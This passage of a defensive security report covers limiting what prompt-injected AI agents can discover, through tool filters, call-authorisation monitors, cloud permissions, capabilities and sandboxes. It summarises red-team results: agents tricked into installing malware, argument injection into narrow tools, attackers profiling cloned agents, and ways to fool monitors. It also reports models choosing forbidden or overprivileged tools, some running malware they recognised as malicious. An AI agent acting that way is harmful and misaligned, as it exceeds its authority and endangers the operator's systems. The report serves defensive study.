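| Hiding resources (r falls to 0.2) | 36% | 18% |
| Removing authority (s falls to 0.1) | 10% | 10% |

The table shows that removing authority works about equally well against both kinds of attack, while hiding works mainly against attackers who start without the knowledge they need. Removing authority is also more robust when attackers change strategy, since they gain little by preparing for an action that the software will refuse. The table does not show that removing authority always works better, because the size of the fall in s is an assumption.

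Many restrictions both hide resources from the agent and prevent it from using them. A sandbox that contains only the files for the current task prevents the agent from listing or opening any others. AgentDojo's tool filter similarly reduces what the agent can find and use by limiting it to tools chosen before it reads any outside text. The objection that hiding resources is only security through obscurity does not apply to the part of such a restriction that removes authority.

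Hiding a resource protects it least when its name is easy to guess. People tend to give storage buckets and servers descriptive names, such as the company's name followed by "backups", and many systems number their records in sequence. Unit 42's investment assistant did not check who owned a numbered transaction, so hiding the list of transactions would have done little to stop an attacker who could try one number after another. A long random name is practically impossible to guess, but the operator then has to protect it like a password.

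An attacker may already know the names of a company's servers, buckets and tools from a former employee, an old document, an error message or published code. A previous attack may also have revealed them, as happened with the web-reading tool in Unit 42's assistant. With these details, the attacker can plan later attacks on the same system in advance. A company can replace a stolen password within minutes, but it will seldom rename everything because someone may have seen a list of names.

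For a public product, an attacker can gather this knowledge by running a copy, without contacting the target. Fendley and colleagues cloned each GitHub project they tested, put the workflow in a private test project with made-up credentials, and ran the agent there. The real project's operator could not see any test calls that the software refused, because the refusals happened on the researchers' own machines. The initial analysis took an average of 52 seconds per workflow, and running the workflow to examine its prompt and tools took another eight minutes and cost $0.62. In the final stage, JAW searched for a working attack, and 90% of the targets that reached this stage took less than an hour.

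Hiding the tool list from a hijacked agent would therefore achieve very little for a widely used product, because a serious attacker would already have the list. A copy of the product shows how it behaves but doesn't reveal a particular customer's credentials, files or messages, so an attacker who needs to discover those must still get the real agent to look.

The attack on Google's action also shows how a partial restriction can leave credentials within an agent's reach. The action let the agent run only commands on an allowlist, and the software removed the credentials from the settings it passed to those commands. But the credentials remained in the program that had started the commands, and an allowed command for reading files could still read them there. Fendley and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the credentials, tools and permissions its task requires, and keeping unnecessary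 or long-lived secrets out of its process. Profiling a copy of the agent would not help an attacker steal a credential that the real agent doesn't have.

Limiting discovery only hides things, but it can still be useful when the agent needs authority that the operator cannot remove. For example, a support agent must be able to open customer records, but it may need only one record for each request. If it can look up a record by account number but cannot list or search the records, an attacker who knows one customer's number can still steal that customer's data. To steal the whole database, the attacker would have to know or guess every number. If the numbers are long and random, most guesses will fail and leave refused requests in the logs.

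## Limiting the tools an agent can see and call

A hijacked agent explores its surroundings by calling tools, so an operator can limit that exploration by providing fewer tools or refusing some calls. The four main designs differ in when they restrict tools or calls and which trusted information they use to do so.

| Design | Decision | When | Trusted information | What an injection can still influence |
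|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimal tool set | Which tools the agent has at all | Before deployment | The operator's knowledge of the job | Any call to any tool in the set |
| Tool filter | Which tools this task needs | After the user's request, before the agent reads outside material | The request and the tool list | Calls to the selected tools, including their arguments |
| Authorisation of each call | Whether a proposed call may run | Just before the call | The request, the operator's rules and records of where values came from | Calls that fit the rules, and any values the rules leave open |
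| Fixed plan | The sequence of steps | After the request, before the agent reads outside material | The request and the tool list | The data that passes between the steps |

### A fixed set of tools

In the simplest design, the operator works out which operations the job requires and connects only the tools that perform them. The debugging agent might get one tool that reads the application's logs and another that shows a server's settings. Nothing the agent reads later can add a tool. But an injection can still make the agent use any of its tools for any purpose, so the protection depends entirely on which tools the operator included.

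*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the tools an agent can see as its standing authority, meaning access it holds whether or not the current task requires it. This authority is often broad. In an example from *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), an agent connected to GitHub through a common type of access token can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can open. An agent that only summarises bug reports would need very few of these tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests that developers are tempted to provide broad tools and credentials from the start because agents are valuable for their flexibility.

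Models do not reliably choose the narrower tool when a broader one is also available. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. MCP servers can attach hints about a tool's effects, but these hints do not prevent an agent from calling the tool, and *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found no earlier evaluation of whether agents use them.

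### Hiding a tool and refusing a call

An agent usually learns about its tools from a list that each MCP server provides, and it uses a tool by sending the server a call. The operator can remove a tool from the list, which hides it from the model, or use software that checks each call and blocks those that aren't allowed.

Hiding a tool makes the model less likely to choose it and gives a hijacked agent less to read. But an attacker who already knows the tool's name and inputs can still use it unless the server refuses the call.

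Telling an agent not to use a tool does not reliably stop it. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested three models on 200 tasks designed so that the most relevant tool was a forbidden one. Without guidance, the models chose forbidden tools in 48% to 68.5% of cases. When the prompt listed the tools they could use, they still chose forbidden ones in up to 37% of cases. The rates would probably be lower in ordinary work, where a forbidden tool is seldom the most relevant one.

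MCP has no built-in way to restrict tools by an agent's identity or role, so the paper adds a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the servers. The proxy removes forbidden tools from the list and also checks every call, which takes less than two milliseconds per request. The paper attributes its guarantee of no forbidden calls to removing the tools from the model's context. That explains why a model choosing from the list would not pick them, but when an attacker supplies a forbidden tool's name, the check on the call stops the attack.

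Refusing calls to a tool without hiding it has a smaller drawback. The tool's description stays in the context, where a hijacked agent can read it and learn which other systems the company uses. The proxy can hide tools and refuse calls with little overhead, so there is little reason to do only one.

### How a shell undoes a narrow tool set

Suppose the operator removes the debugging agent's tools for listing files, looking up cloud resources and testing network connections, but keeps one that runs shell commands. Through the shell, a program that runs whatever commands it receives, the agent can still do all three if the host has the usual programs for them. It can also list the running processes and print the environment variables, which none of the removed tools did.

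The number of tools an agent has is a poor measure of what it can discover. A single tool that runs Python code or sends any query to a database can let the agent explore whatever the code or the database account can access.

Operators often provide a shell anyway. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) points to production systems and popular open-source projects that give agents full shell access to make them more autonomous. An allowlist of commands narrows this access, but many harmless-looking commands can read or list information, and the attack on Google's GitHub action used such commands to reach the credentials. If an agent needs a shell, the effective limits are the sandbox around it and the permissions of the account it runs under.

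### Single-purpose tools with unchecked arguments

A narrow tool that doesn't check its arguments can also let an agent run arbitrary shell commands. In their main experiments, Lupinacci and colleagues gave 18 models a tool for running commands and tried to make them install malware on a test machine. They counted a model as vulnerable if any of up to 18 attempts succeeded. Seventeen models were vulnerable to a direct instruction, 15 to an instruction hidden in a retrieved document, and all 18 to a request from another agent. Five models ran the malware after recognising it as malicious. The researchers conclude that these models treat the ability to do something as permission to do it.

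They then tested whether narrower tools would prevent this, using GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The narrower tool was only supposed to check whether a network address responds, but it passed the model's argument to a command line. The injected instruction made the models add a second command after the address. All three models were vulnerable, whether the instruction came directly from the user or was in a document.

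The same attack failed when the researchers divided the work between two agents. One agent read the malicious document and passed the request to the other, which held the tool. The second agent extracted the address and ignored the rest. This defence was unreliable because it depended on how the second model happened to interpret the message. When the researchers replaced the tool with one built on a file-search program that can also run other commands, the attack succeeded against all three models, even with two agents.

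The study gives no success rates for these narrower tools, and its models date from 2025. Newer models might misuse such tools less often, but the operator can fix the flaw in the tools themselves. The tool for checking addresses should accept only a valid address and pass it on as a single value that no shell interprets. The operator, not the model, should also set the underlying program's options. Programmers prevent SQL injection in much the same way, and the method works here because ordinary software reads the argument.

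This validation keeps the tool to its purpose, but it doesn't show that the user wanted a particular call. A compromised agent could still check every address on the internal network, one valid request at a time. To prevent this, the operator would need another rule that limits the agent to the addresses involved in its current task.

### Choosing tools from the user's request

A tool filter narrows the set of tools an agent can use for each task. The model receives the user's request and the full list of tools, and names those it expects to need. The software then runs the agent with only those tools. Because the model chooses before it reads any emails, web pages or logs, an injection in that material cannot add a tool. Tool descriptions from an untrusted server can still mislead the model when it chooses.

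If an engineer asks the debugging agent to summarise last night's errors, the filter might select only the log reader. An injected log entry then could not make the agent list the company's storage buckets. But if the engineer asks the agent to find and fix a fault, the right tools depend on what the logs contain. The filter would have to select nearly everything or risk leaving out a tool the agent later needs.

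AgentDojo included an early version of this filter in 2024. With GPT-4o as the agent, the filter reduced the attack success rate from 47.7% to 7.5%, while the share of user tasks completed under attack rose from 50% to 56%. It worked well because many of the user tasks only required reading, whereas the attacker's goals required sending or changing something. The result is weak evidence that the filter limits discovery, because an attacker exploring a system mainly needs the reading tools that the filter leaves in place.

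The attack was a fixed message that did not take the filter into account. AgentDojo reports that in 17% of its cases, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack. It adds that when a user sets several tasks in one conversation, the injection could get around the filter by telling the agent to wait until a later task provides the right tools.

### Authorising each call and its arguments

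*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) sorts AgentDojo's 629 attack cases by the tools they require. In 524 cases, the attack needs at least one tool that the user's task does not. In another 85, the attack uses only tools that the task also needs, but changes a sensitive argument, such as the recipient of a payment. The other 20 involve no comparable tool call. A filter that allowed only the tools each task needs would stop the 524 attacks but none of the 85.

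To catch a changed argument, a monitor outside the model has to examine each call before it runs. It compares the proposed tool and arguments with rules for the task, then allows the call, refuses it or sends it for review. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes a monitor called Progent, which uses a language model to derive the rules from the user's task and ordinary software to enforce them. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a similar monitor that makes a plan once, from the trusted objective and a fixed tool catalogue. Code checks each call against the plan, and a reasoning model examines only the calls that do not fit.

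Even good rules can leave out a legitimate step, so Progent can update its rules based on tool results. This lets untrusted text influence what the monitor permits. An injection could try to persuade the updating model that the task requires a malicious call. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Progent's developers tried such attacks themselves and reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%.

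*ActGuard* (2026) has the agent's model predict at each step which tools might plausibly come next, and the monitor uses that prediction when it audits the following call. Because there is no complete plan to follow, the agent can adapt to what it finds, but the model may have read an injection by the time it makes a prediction.

ToolFence keeps untrusted text out of an agent's initial permissions and restricts how new ones can be added. A separate model writes the initial list after seeing only the user's request and tool information that the operator has reviewed. Each permission specifies a tool, where its sensitive arguments must come from and usually how many times the agent may use it. A monitor that doesn't use a language model checks every call against the list. If no permission fits, another isolated model reviews the request for a new permission and may grant it. Tool results can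 supply a value that a permission calls for, but they can't create a permission.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the recipient named in a particular bill. ToolFence allows one payment and requires the account number to come from that bill. If an email tells the agent to pay a different account, the monitor blocks the payment, even though the tool and the amount are correct. If an engineer asks the debugging agent to restart a named server, ToolFence could permit one restart of that server. The agent could not use that permission to restart another machine or widen a role's access, even if a log entry told it to.

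The protection depends on the user naming a trustworthy source. An attacker who can alter the bill can still change where the money goes. In one of ToolFence's tests, the user's request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's, and the monitor accepted it.

### Fixing the plan before reading

Fixing the whole sequence of steps in advance limits an agent further. In CaMeL, a system from 2025, one language model writes a short program from the user's request alone, and a restricted interpreter runs it. When the program needs information from untrusted text, a second model that cannot call tools extracts it. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call against security policies.

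For the debugging agent, the program might read last night's errors, extract the name of the failing server, fetch that server's settings and write a report. An injected log entry could not add a step that lists the storage buckets, but it could supply a false server name, so that the agent fetches the settings of a machine the attacker chose. A policy could prevent this by requiring the name to come from a trusted source, but the log might be the only place the real name appears. The injected entry could also make the diagnosis wrong.

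*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tests this kind of attack, in which the injection tampers with the user's task rather than replacing it. *Learning to Inject* (2026) says fixed plans leave injections no opportunity to influence the order of the agent's actions. That is true of a plan with a single sequence of steps. But if the program chooses between two branches based on something in the log, an injection may determine which branch runs, although it still can't add a third.

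A fixed plan limits discovery more than the other three designs, because the agent looks only where the program specifies. It is also the least suited to debugging, since an engineer normally decides what to examine next after seeing the last result. To be useful for debugging, the program would need to include broad searches from the start, and a hijacked agent would then have their results in its context anyway.

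### How ToolFence compares

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four benchmarks with four models: Qwen3-max, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemma 3 27B. The table gives their results for Qwen3-max on AgentDojo and AgentLAB. AgentLAB spreads an injection over several records, such as emails, calendar entries and files, and the malicious step becomes available only after the agent has made several legitimate discovery calls. Utility is the share of tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.

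| Defence | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo: utility | AgentLAB: attack success | AgentLAB: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 66.3% | 76.3% | 62.4% |
| Tool filter | 1.5% | 48.3% | 40.4% | 45.3% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 43.1% | 35.2% | 40.1% |
| ToolFence | 0% | 64.3% | 29.4% | 61.1% |

On AgentDojo, ToolFence stopped every attack against all four models and lowered utility by only about two percentage points. Under attack, the Qwen3-max agent completed 62.1% of its tasks with ToolFence and 55.2% without it. The tool filter was also effective, but it made the agent fail many more tasks. AgentDojo's developers had found no such increase in 2024. The difference may be partly due to the newer models or to changes that Li and colleagues made to the filter to run it on their software.

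Another experiment, with Llama 3.3 70B, removed parts of ToolFence in turn. It used the Agent Security Bench, which combines injections in tool results with poisoned memories.

| Version | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4% | 40.1% |
| Full ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% |
| Without checks on arguments | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| Without new permissions during the task | 4.8% | 35.8% |

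Much of the security comes from checking arguments, which fits the earlier finding that a tool's name alone gives too little information about a call. The ability to add permissions during the task made the agent more useful and barely affected the attack success rate. Without this ability, the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with no defence.

Li and colleagues did not test ToolFence against attacks adapted to it. They used six fixed attack wordings on AgentDojo, and on AgentLAB they replayed, unchanged, more elaborate injections that had been optimised against a different model. *AttriGuard* (2026) warns that testing with fixed attacks can substantially overestimate a defence's robustness. An attacker who knew about ToolFence could write an injection that presents a malicious call as a necessary step, in the hope that the reviewing model would permit it. Li and colleagues attribute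 some of the AgentLAB failures to overly broad permissions granted this way.

Some evidence suggests that checks outside the model resist persistent attackers better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against an adaptive attacker in more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held used ordinary software to check the model's replies, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But that software only had to recognise known secrets in a reply. Deciding which tool calls a vague request authorises is harder, and ToolFence leaves part of that decision to language models.

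ToolFence also restricts discovery less than its results might suggest. An agent can use a read permission any number of times. The reviewing model is instructed to treat reading as low risk and to grant a new read permission unless it plainly serves a different goal. A hijacked debugging agent could therefore probably get permission to list the company's servers, since this is a reasonable step in finding a fault. The tests measured whether attacks achieved their final goal, not how much the agent learned along the way.

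### Learning from earlier runs

A monitor can also use an agent's past work to learn what legitimate calls look like. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks each call in up to three stages. It first examines the sequence of calls and where each argument came from, and allows or blocks the call if the pattern is clear. If not, it looks for the sensitive arguments in a list of values from earlier legitimate runs and checks that they come from a trusted source. If the call is still in doubt, a language model compares it with the user's request.

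The researchers built two versions of the first stage, one with a trained classifier and one with hand-written tests combined into rules. They tested both, along with Progent, on recorded runs from seven agents driven by models such as Qwen 3.5-35B and GPT-4o-mini. Some recordings came from the AgentDojo benchmark and from AgentDyn, which has more open-ended tasks. Others came from Agent-Sentry Bench, a larger set of 5,380 recordings that the researchers created. CaMeL doesn't work on recorded runs, so they compared it only on the AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks.

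| Defence | Agent-Sentry Bench: attacks blocked | Agent-Sentry Bench: legitimate runs allowed | AgentDojo and AgentDyn: attacks blocked | AgentDojo and AgentDyn: legitimate runs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry, classifier | 96.8% | 96.4% | 91.2% | 69.1% |
| Agent-Sentry, rules | 95.3% | 89.3% | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| Progent | 97.7% | 69.2% | 88.4% | 93.7% |
| CaMeL | Not tested | Not tested | 99.3% | 31.0% |

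These figures are not directly comparable with ToolFence's. The recordings include only attacks that had succeeded against an undefended agent, so blocking 93.2% means 6.8% of those attacks would still succeed. The success rate among all attempted attacks would be lower.

The paper's abstract gives better results for AgentDojo and AgentDyn than the table does, with 94.3% of attacks blocked and 95.1% of legitimate runs allowed. Sequeira and colleagues got these results by fitting the rules to every recording and then testing them on the same recordings. They justify this by noting that the policies for Progent and CaMeL also drew on the whole benchmark. The table's figures for Agent-Sentry come from recordings held back from fitting, so they are a better guide to how it would handle new tasks.

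Progent's low score for legitimate runs on the larger benchmark shows why a list of permitted values can be too crude. In some tasks the user wanted to email a particular colleague, while in others the attacker wanted the agent to email that same colleague. Progent had to permit the address for both or for neither, whereas Agent-Sentry could take into account whether the address came from the user.

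The attackers did not adapt here either. The researchers changed only the wording of the injection, and Agent-Sentry blocked 90.8% to 92.3% of attacks with each of three wordings. They replayed recordings, so an attacker could not respond to a refusal. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that an attack closely imitating legitimate work, such as a realistic fake invoice, could get through. They add that the agent's own model reports where its arguments came from, and that the checks on those reports are imperfect.

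Imitation would be a particular problem for the debugging agent. Agent-Sentry's language model treats commands inside retrieved text as a sign of attack, but genuine repair notes are full of commands. The model might therefore block real repairs, or the wording might do little to help it distinguish attacks from genuine notes. More importantly for reconnaissance, Agent-Sentry examines only calls that change something or send something out, so a hijacked agent can enumerate everything its reading tools can reach.

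### Separating reading from changing

Besides narrower tools for debugging agents, Shah recommends that a person approve any command that changes the company's systems. He also proposes software that sorts the agent's proposed actions by risk. It would allow the agent to read freely, require a person's approval for changes, and block shell commands and changes to permissions. This would have stopped most of the LogJack attacks whether or not the model recognised them, although Shah did not test it.

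Blocking the shell would also block commands that engineers use for diagnosis. The operator could replace the most useful ones with narrow tools that check their arguments, such as one that shows a named server's recent errors. The agent could then investigate without being able to run arbitrary commands, and an engineer could make or approve the repair.

An agent with read-only access can still find out what a system contains, because descriptions of cloud resources can include the names and settings of servers, storage buckets and roles. Shah argues that an agent limited to reading logs and describing cloud resources cannot be exploited to gain wider permissions or run hostile code. This is right about what the agent can do directly, but under his proposed rules the software would automatically approve every request for such descriptions.

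A hijacked agent can use what it learns this way to make a later attack more convincing. For example, if it has found the correct name of a role, it can propose a change that looks like a real repair, and an engineer may approve it. Li and colleagues note that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts. Approval is more useful if the engineer sees exactly what will change and where the agent got the idea. An engineer who learns that a request for wider permissions came from a customer's error message has a good reason to refuse.

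The operator can also limit enumeration by narrowing the reading tools. A tool that shows the settings of one named server reveals less than one that lists every server, and the monitor can require the engineer's request to include the server's name. This makes the agent less useful when nobody knows which server has failed. The agent may then need a tool that produces a list, and the permissions of the cloud role behind that tool determine how much the list contains.

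## Limiting what files, data and cloud accounts reveal

Systems that store data usually let operators grant permission to list separately from permission to read. An agent that can list storage buckets can get the name of every bucket in the account, whereas opening a bucket's contents requires read permission and the bucket's name. A hijacked agent that can read but not list must therefore get the names from somewhere else.

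The distinction between looking up a known name and listing all the names is much older than cloud computing. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes an airline whose booking clerks can make and cancel reservations for passengers whose names they know. Gate staff can also print the passenger list for their flights. The airline might deny booking clerks that list so that a police request for it goes to a manager.

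The operator should first remove the agent's permission to read anything its job doesn't require, because hiding names doesn't stop an attacker who already has them. Permission to list is still worth removing after that, because a name alone can be useful to an attacker. Some of LogJack's injected commands, for example, contain role names.

### One log group instead of the whole account

Amazon's cloud, AWS, stores application logs in log groups, typically one for each application. A log group contains log streams, such as one for each server. Suppose a company's web shop starts failing, and an engineer gives the debugging agent the name of the shop's log group. The agent lists the streams in that group, searches the group for recent errors, and reads the stream from the failing server. It can do all of this without a list of the other log groups.

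An AWS policy grants a role certain actions on certain resources. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon CloudWatch Logs* (July 2026 version) lists the resource types an operator can specify for each action. If it lists none for an action, the operator must grant that action on all resources or not at all.

| Action | What it returns | Can the operator limit it to one log group? |
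|---|---|---|
| DescribeLogGroups | All log groups in the account | No |
| ListLogGroups | All log groups in the account | No |
| DescribeQueries | Log queries that are scheduled, running or recent in the account | No |
| DescribeLogStreams | The streams in a named log group | Yes |
| FilterLogEvents | Entries in a named log group, with an optional search pattern | Yes |
| GetLogEvents | Entries in a named log stream | Yes, or to a single stream |

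The debugging agent needs only the last three actions, and the operator can grant them for the web shop's log group alone. If the agent then follows an injected log entry and tries to open the payroll system's logs, AWS denies the request, even if the entry gives the correct name. AWS also denies requests to list log groups.

By a count of the reference, an operator cannot limit 23 of this service's 30 listing actions to particular resources, but can limit every action that returns log entries. For some actions, an operator can instead restrict access with tags, which are labels attached to resources. According to AWS's *describe-log-groups*, tags cannot restrict access to DescribeLogGroups. The caller can filter the command's results by the start of a name, but a hijacked agent could leave the filter out.

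An agent that runs more advanced searches may still need the all-or-nothing permission to list every log group. AWS has a separate query service for these searches, and an operator can limit the permission to start a query to one log group, but the reference also links that operation to DescribeLogGroups. FilterLogEvents has no such link and is enough for simple searches.

These limits inconvenience people more than agents, because an agent that requests a log group by name doesn't need the web console. AWS's *Using identity-based policies (IAM policies) for CloudWatch Logs* explains that console users need permission to describe other resources in the account. A user's comment on an AWS support page shows the error they get when they lack the DescribeLogGroups permission.

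If the engineer doesn't know which application has failed, the alarm that reported the fault might be able to supply the log group's name.

Even with these limits, a hijacked agent can read everything in the log group. Logs often mention other resources by name, such as the address of a database that refused a connection, so the agent can learn about those resources without permission to list them.

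### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Narrow permissions follow from the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out for both programs and users. They argue that it limits the damage from an accident or error, and that investigators have fewer programs to check if someone misuses a privilege.

Ordinary operating systems make the principle hard to follow because they attach permissions to accounts. An access control list records which accounts may open a file, and any program running under one of those accounts may open it too. A coding agent that an engineer starts can therefore usually open every file the engineer can, including files unrelated to its task.

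When a Unix program opens a file by name, the system checks the account the program runs under and doesn't require a credential for that particular file. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it, and compares it to a door that opens by itself for anyone deemed worthy.

Ambient authority makes discovery useful to an attacker because once a hijacked agent has a file's name, its account supplies the permission to access it. The agent can usually find names by browsing the same directory tree that every other program uses. Permissions are also set per account rather than per task, so two runs of the debugging agent under the same role have the same permissions, even if one is investigating the web shop and the other the payroll system.

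A program that acts for more than one party can also use the wrong party's authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the original example, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

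Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the company and the user, with no way to specify which one to use. Tymshare let programs choose between the two explicitly, but some applications soon needed more than two.

A hijacked agent can misuse its authority in much the same way, by using the operator's permission on a resource the attacker names. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post by a security vendor, predicts that agents will greatly increase the number of programs open to this confusion. It recommends Hardy's own remedy, capabilities.

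### Object capabilities

Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object it names. In an object-capability system, the ticket is a reference to the object itself, and a program can use only the references it has created or received. In such a system, Tymshare's compiler would have held a reference to the statistics file and received another from the user for the debugging output. Knowing the billing file's name would not have helped a user who had no reference to it.

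Because a reference both identifies an object and authorises its use, programs need no shared directory of names to search. Miller and colleagues add that a program can pass a reference only to another program it can already contact. Two groups of programs that start with no connection therefore cannot create one by exchanging references. This means an operator could work out everything an agent might reach before the agent starts, though that might be a great deal if the agent has many references.

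Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in a formal model that access control lists and capabilities are fundamentally different (*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*). Many researchers once regarded them as two ways to record the same permissions, but Miller and colleagues had already argued that this view ignores how permissions change while programs run.

A hijacked agent can still do harm with the capabilities it holds. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that removing ambient authority makes it possible to avoid confused deputies but doesn't guarantee it. If the operator gives the debugging agent one reference for reading the shop's logs and another for changing its settings, an injection can still cause the agent to make a harmful change. But the injection can't supply a reference to the payroll system, because text alone can't serve as a reference.

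### How Capsicum removes global namespaces

Few companies could replace their operating systems with one built entirely on capabilities. *Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) describes a way to add capabilities to Unix. Capsicum has been part of FreeBSD, a version of Unix, since release 9.0, according to FreeBSD's *CAPSICUM(4)* (2022).

When a Unix program opens a file, the operating system gives it a number called a file descriptor, which the program then uses instead of the file's name. Capsicum turns a descriptor into a capability by attaching a set of permitted operations, chosen from about 60. A descriptor for a log file might permit reading but not writing.

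The program first opens whatever it needs and then enters capability mode. After that, the operating system denies it access to global namespaces, which are the sets of names that all programs on the machine share. These include file paths, process IDs and network addresses. Any program it starts inherits the restriction, and none of them can lift it.

The program can still open new files inside a folder if it holds a descriptor for that folder. For example, with a descriptor for the system's library folder, it can open a library by name, but it cannot open the password file by giving the full path or by going up one level from the library folder.

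An intruder could explore other namespaces besides file paths. Unix also has an interface for system information that can reveal running processes and network connections, and Capsicum allows access to only about 30 of the interface's 3,000 parameters. Watson and colleagues compared Capsicum with the sandboxes that the Chromium browser used at the time to isolate the code that displays web pages. The Windows sandbox generally kept that code away from the user's files but might still let it contact any server on the internet. One of the Linux sandboxes restricted access to files but left network access completely open.

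Adapting a program can be easy. The researchers put tcpdump, a tool that displays network traffic, into capability mode by adding two lines of code. It could then no longer look up the names of network addresses, because it tried to read a settings file only after the restriction had taken effect. They fixed this by sending the lookups to a separate service on the same machine. The gzip compression tool needed 409 extra lines, about 16% more code, and the sandbox added a constant 2.4 milliseconds to each run.

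The tcpdump problem would be much worse for a debugging agent, because nobody knows in advance which files and programs it will need. Starting another program normally requires a file path, so an ordinary shell wouldn't work in capability mode without changes. Operators who need a shell usually run the agent in a container or virtual machine instead, where it has its own small set of files and processes. The agent cannot name anything outside that set unless the operator connects it to the container or virtual machine, or the isolation fails.

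### Read boundaries and NVIDIA's ranking

A file-read boundary applies the same idea to an agent's workspace, the folder that contains its current project. The agent can open files there but not elsewhere on the disk, where an engineer might keep login keys, browser data and other projects. In practice, the agent also needs to read the programs and libraries that its commands use.

The operating system has to enforce the boundary. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (2026) explains that the agent's own software can check a command before it runs but cannot monitor what happens once that command starts another program. Attackers often exploit this by using an approved tool to call a forbidden one. An operating-system sandbox covers every process inside it, however the process started.

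NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests the company's own systems by attacking them, lists three controls as mandatory: blocking network connections to arbitrary sites, blocking writes outside the workspace, and blocking writes to the agent's configuration files. It recommends blocking reads outside the workspace but does not list this as mandatory.

The Red Team makes some controls mandatory because they stop the most serious attacks. Egress control prevents an attacker from sending data out or controlling the machine remotely without a further exploit. Blocking writes outside the workspace prevents attackers from planting files that run automatically, which could let them persist or escape the sandbox. An agent's configuration files can also contain commands, which often run outside the sandbox. The recommended controls reduce the remaining risk, partly by making it harder to enumerate and explore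 the host.

This ranking makes sense if the main worry is theft, because data is of little use to an attacker who can't get it out. But it underrates read boundaries in two cases. A hijacked agent can use what it reads inside the company, for example by using a password it finds to log in to a database it is allowed to contact. It may also be able to send data out through a permitted service. The Red Team bases the ranking on its experience and gives no measurements, so the guidance doesn't show how much either control would reduce successful attacks.

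NVIDIA's suggested policy is stricter than the ranking implies. It lets the agent read and write freely in its workspace, apart from configuration files, and allows specific exceptions such as reading one login key. It blocks everything else, which would include most reads elsewhere on the disk, unless the user approves. A company-wide rule blocks access to the most sensitive files even if the user approves it.

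A read boundary does not protect secrets inside the workspace. NVIDIA notes that project folders often contain files with access tokens, which a hijacked agent could open without crossing the boundary.

### Separate accounts, short-lived environments and filtered views

An operator that cannot narrow a listing permission can instead keep fewer resources in the account it covers. Suppose the company moves the web shop into a separate cloud account. An agent with permission to list all log groups there would find only the shop's, because the payroll system's logs would be in another account. Separate accounts would also have limited the damage from the AgentCore roles that Unit 42 found, whose permissions covered a whole account.

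Links between accounts can undo the separation between them. AWS lets a company connect several accounts to a central monitoring account, where DescribeLogGroups can also show data from the connected accounts. The monitoring account may therefore be the worst place to run a debugging agent if the goal is to limit what it can discover, even though it is an obvious choice.

Short-lived sandboxes limit what an agent can learn from earlier work. The operator creates a sandbox for one task, copies in the necessary files and deletes the sandbox afterwards. NVIDIA recommends managing a sandbox's lifetime because code, intellectual property and secrets otherwise accumulate in it. Deleting the sandbox also removes any malicious instructions stored there, but not those in a mailbox or database outside it. During the task, a hijacked agent can still read whatever the operator copied in.

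Filtered views limit what an agent can learn from a database. A filtered view is a stored query that can be read like a table but returns only selected rows and columns. The operator lets the agent's database account query the view but not the tables behind it. For example, a support agent might get a view that shows the current customer's orders without payment details. Trusted software has to supply the current customer's identity to the database, because a hijacked agent could name someone else.

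Database views could have limited the attack on the 2024 shopping chatbot. The shop could have given the chatbot read-only access to two views, one of its products and one of the current customer's record. The model could still have generated a command to cut every price, but the database would have rejected it. Queries through those views could not have returned another customer's address.

A filter can reveal more than the operator intends. Saltzer and Schroeder's examples include a filter that shows only salaries below $15,000 and one that releases average salaries but not individual ones. They warn that someone may still be able to infer individual values statistically. An agent that can run unlimited queries has many chances to do this. For instance, it could work out one employee's salary by subtracting the total for everyone else in the department from the department's total.

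Operators can filter logs too. AWS can detect and redact sensitive information in log entries, and viewing the original text requires a separate permission called Unmask. The debugging agent rarely needs a customer's card number to diagnose a crash, so the operator can withhold that permission. Redaction protects only the information its rules detect.

### Credential brokering

An agent often needs a password or access token to use a service. With credential brokering, a proxy outside the agent's environment holds the credential and adds it to approved requests, so a hijacked agent cannot find it in a file or environment variable. NVIDIA recommends this approach, which it calls secret injection.

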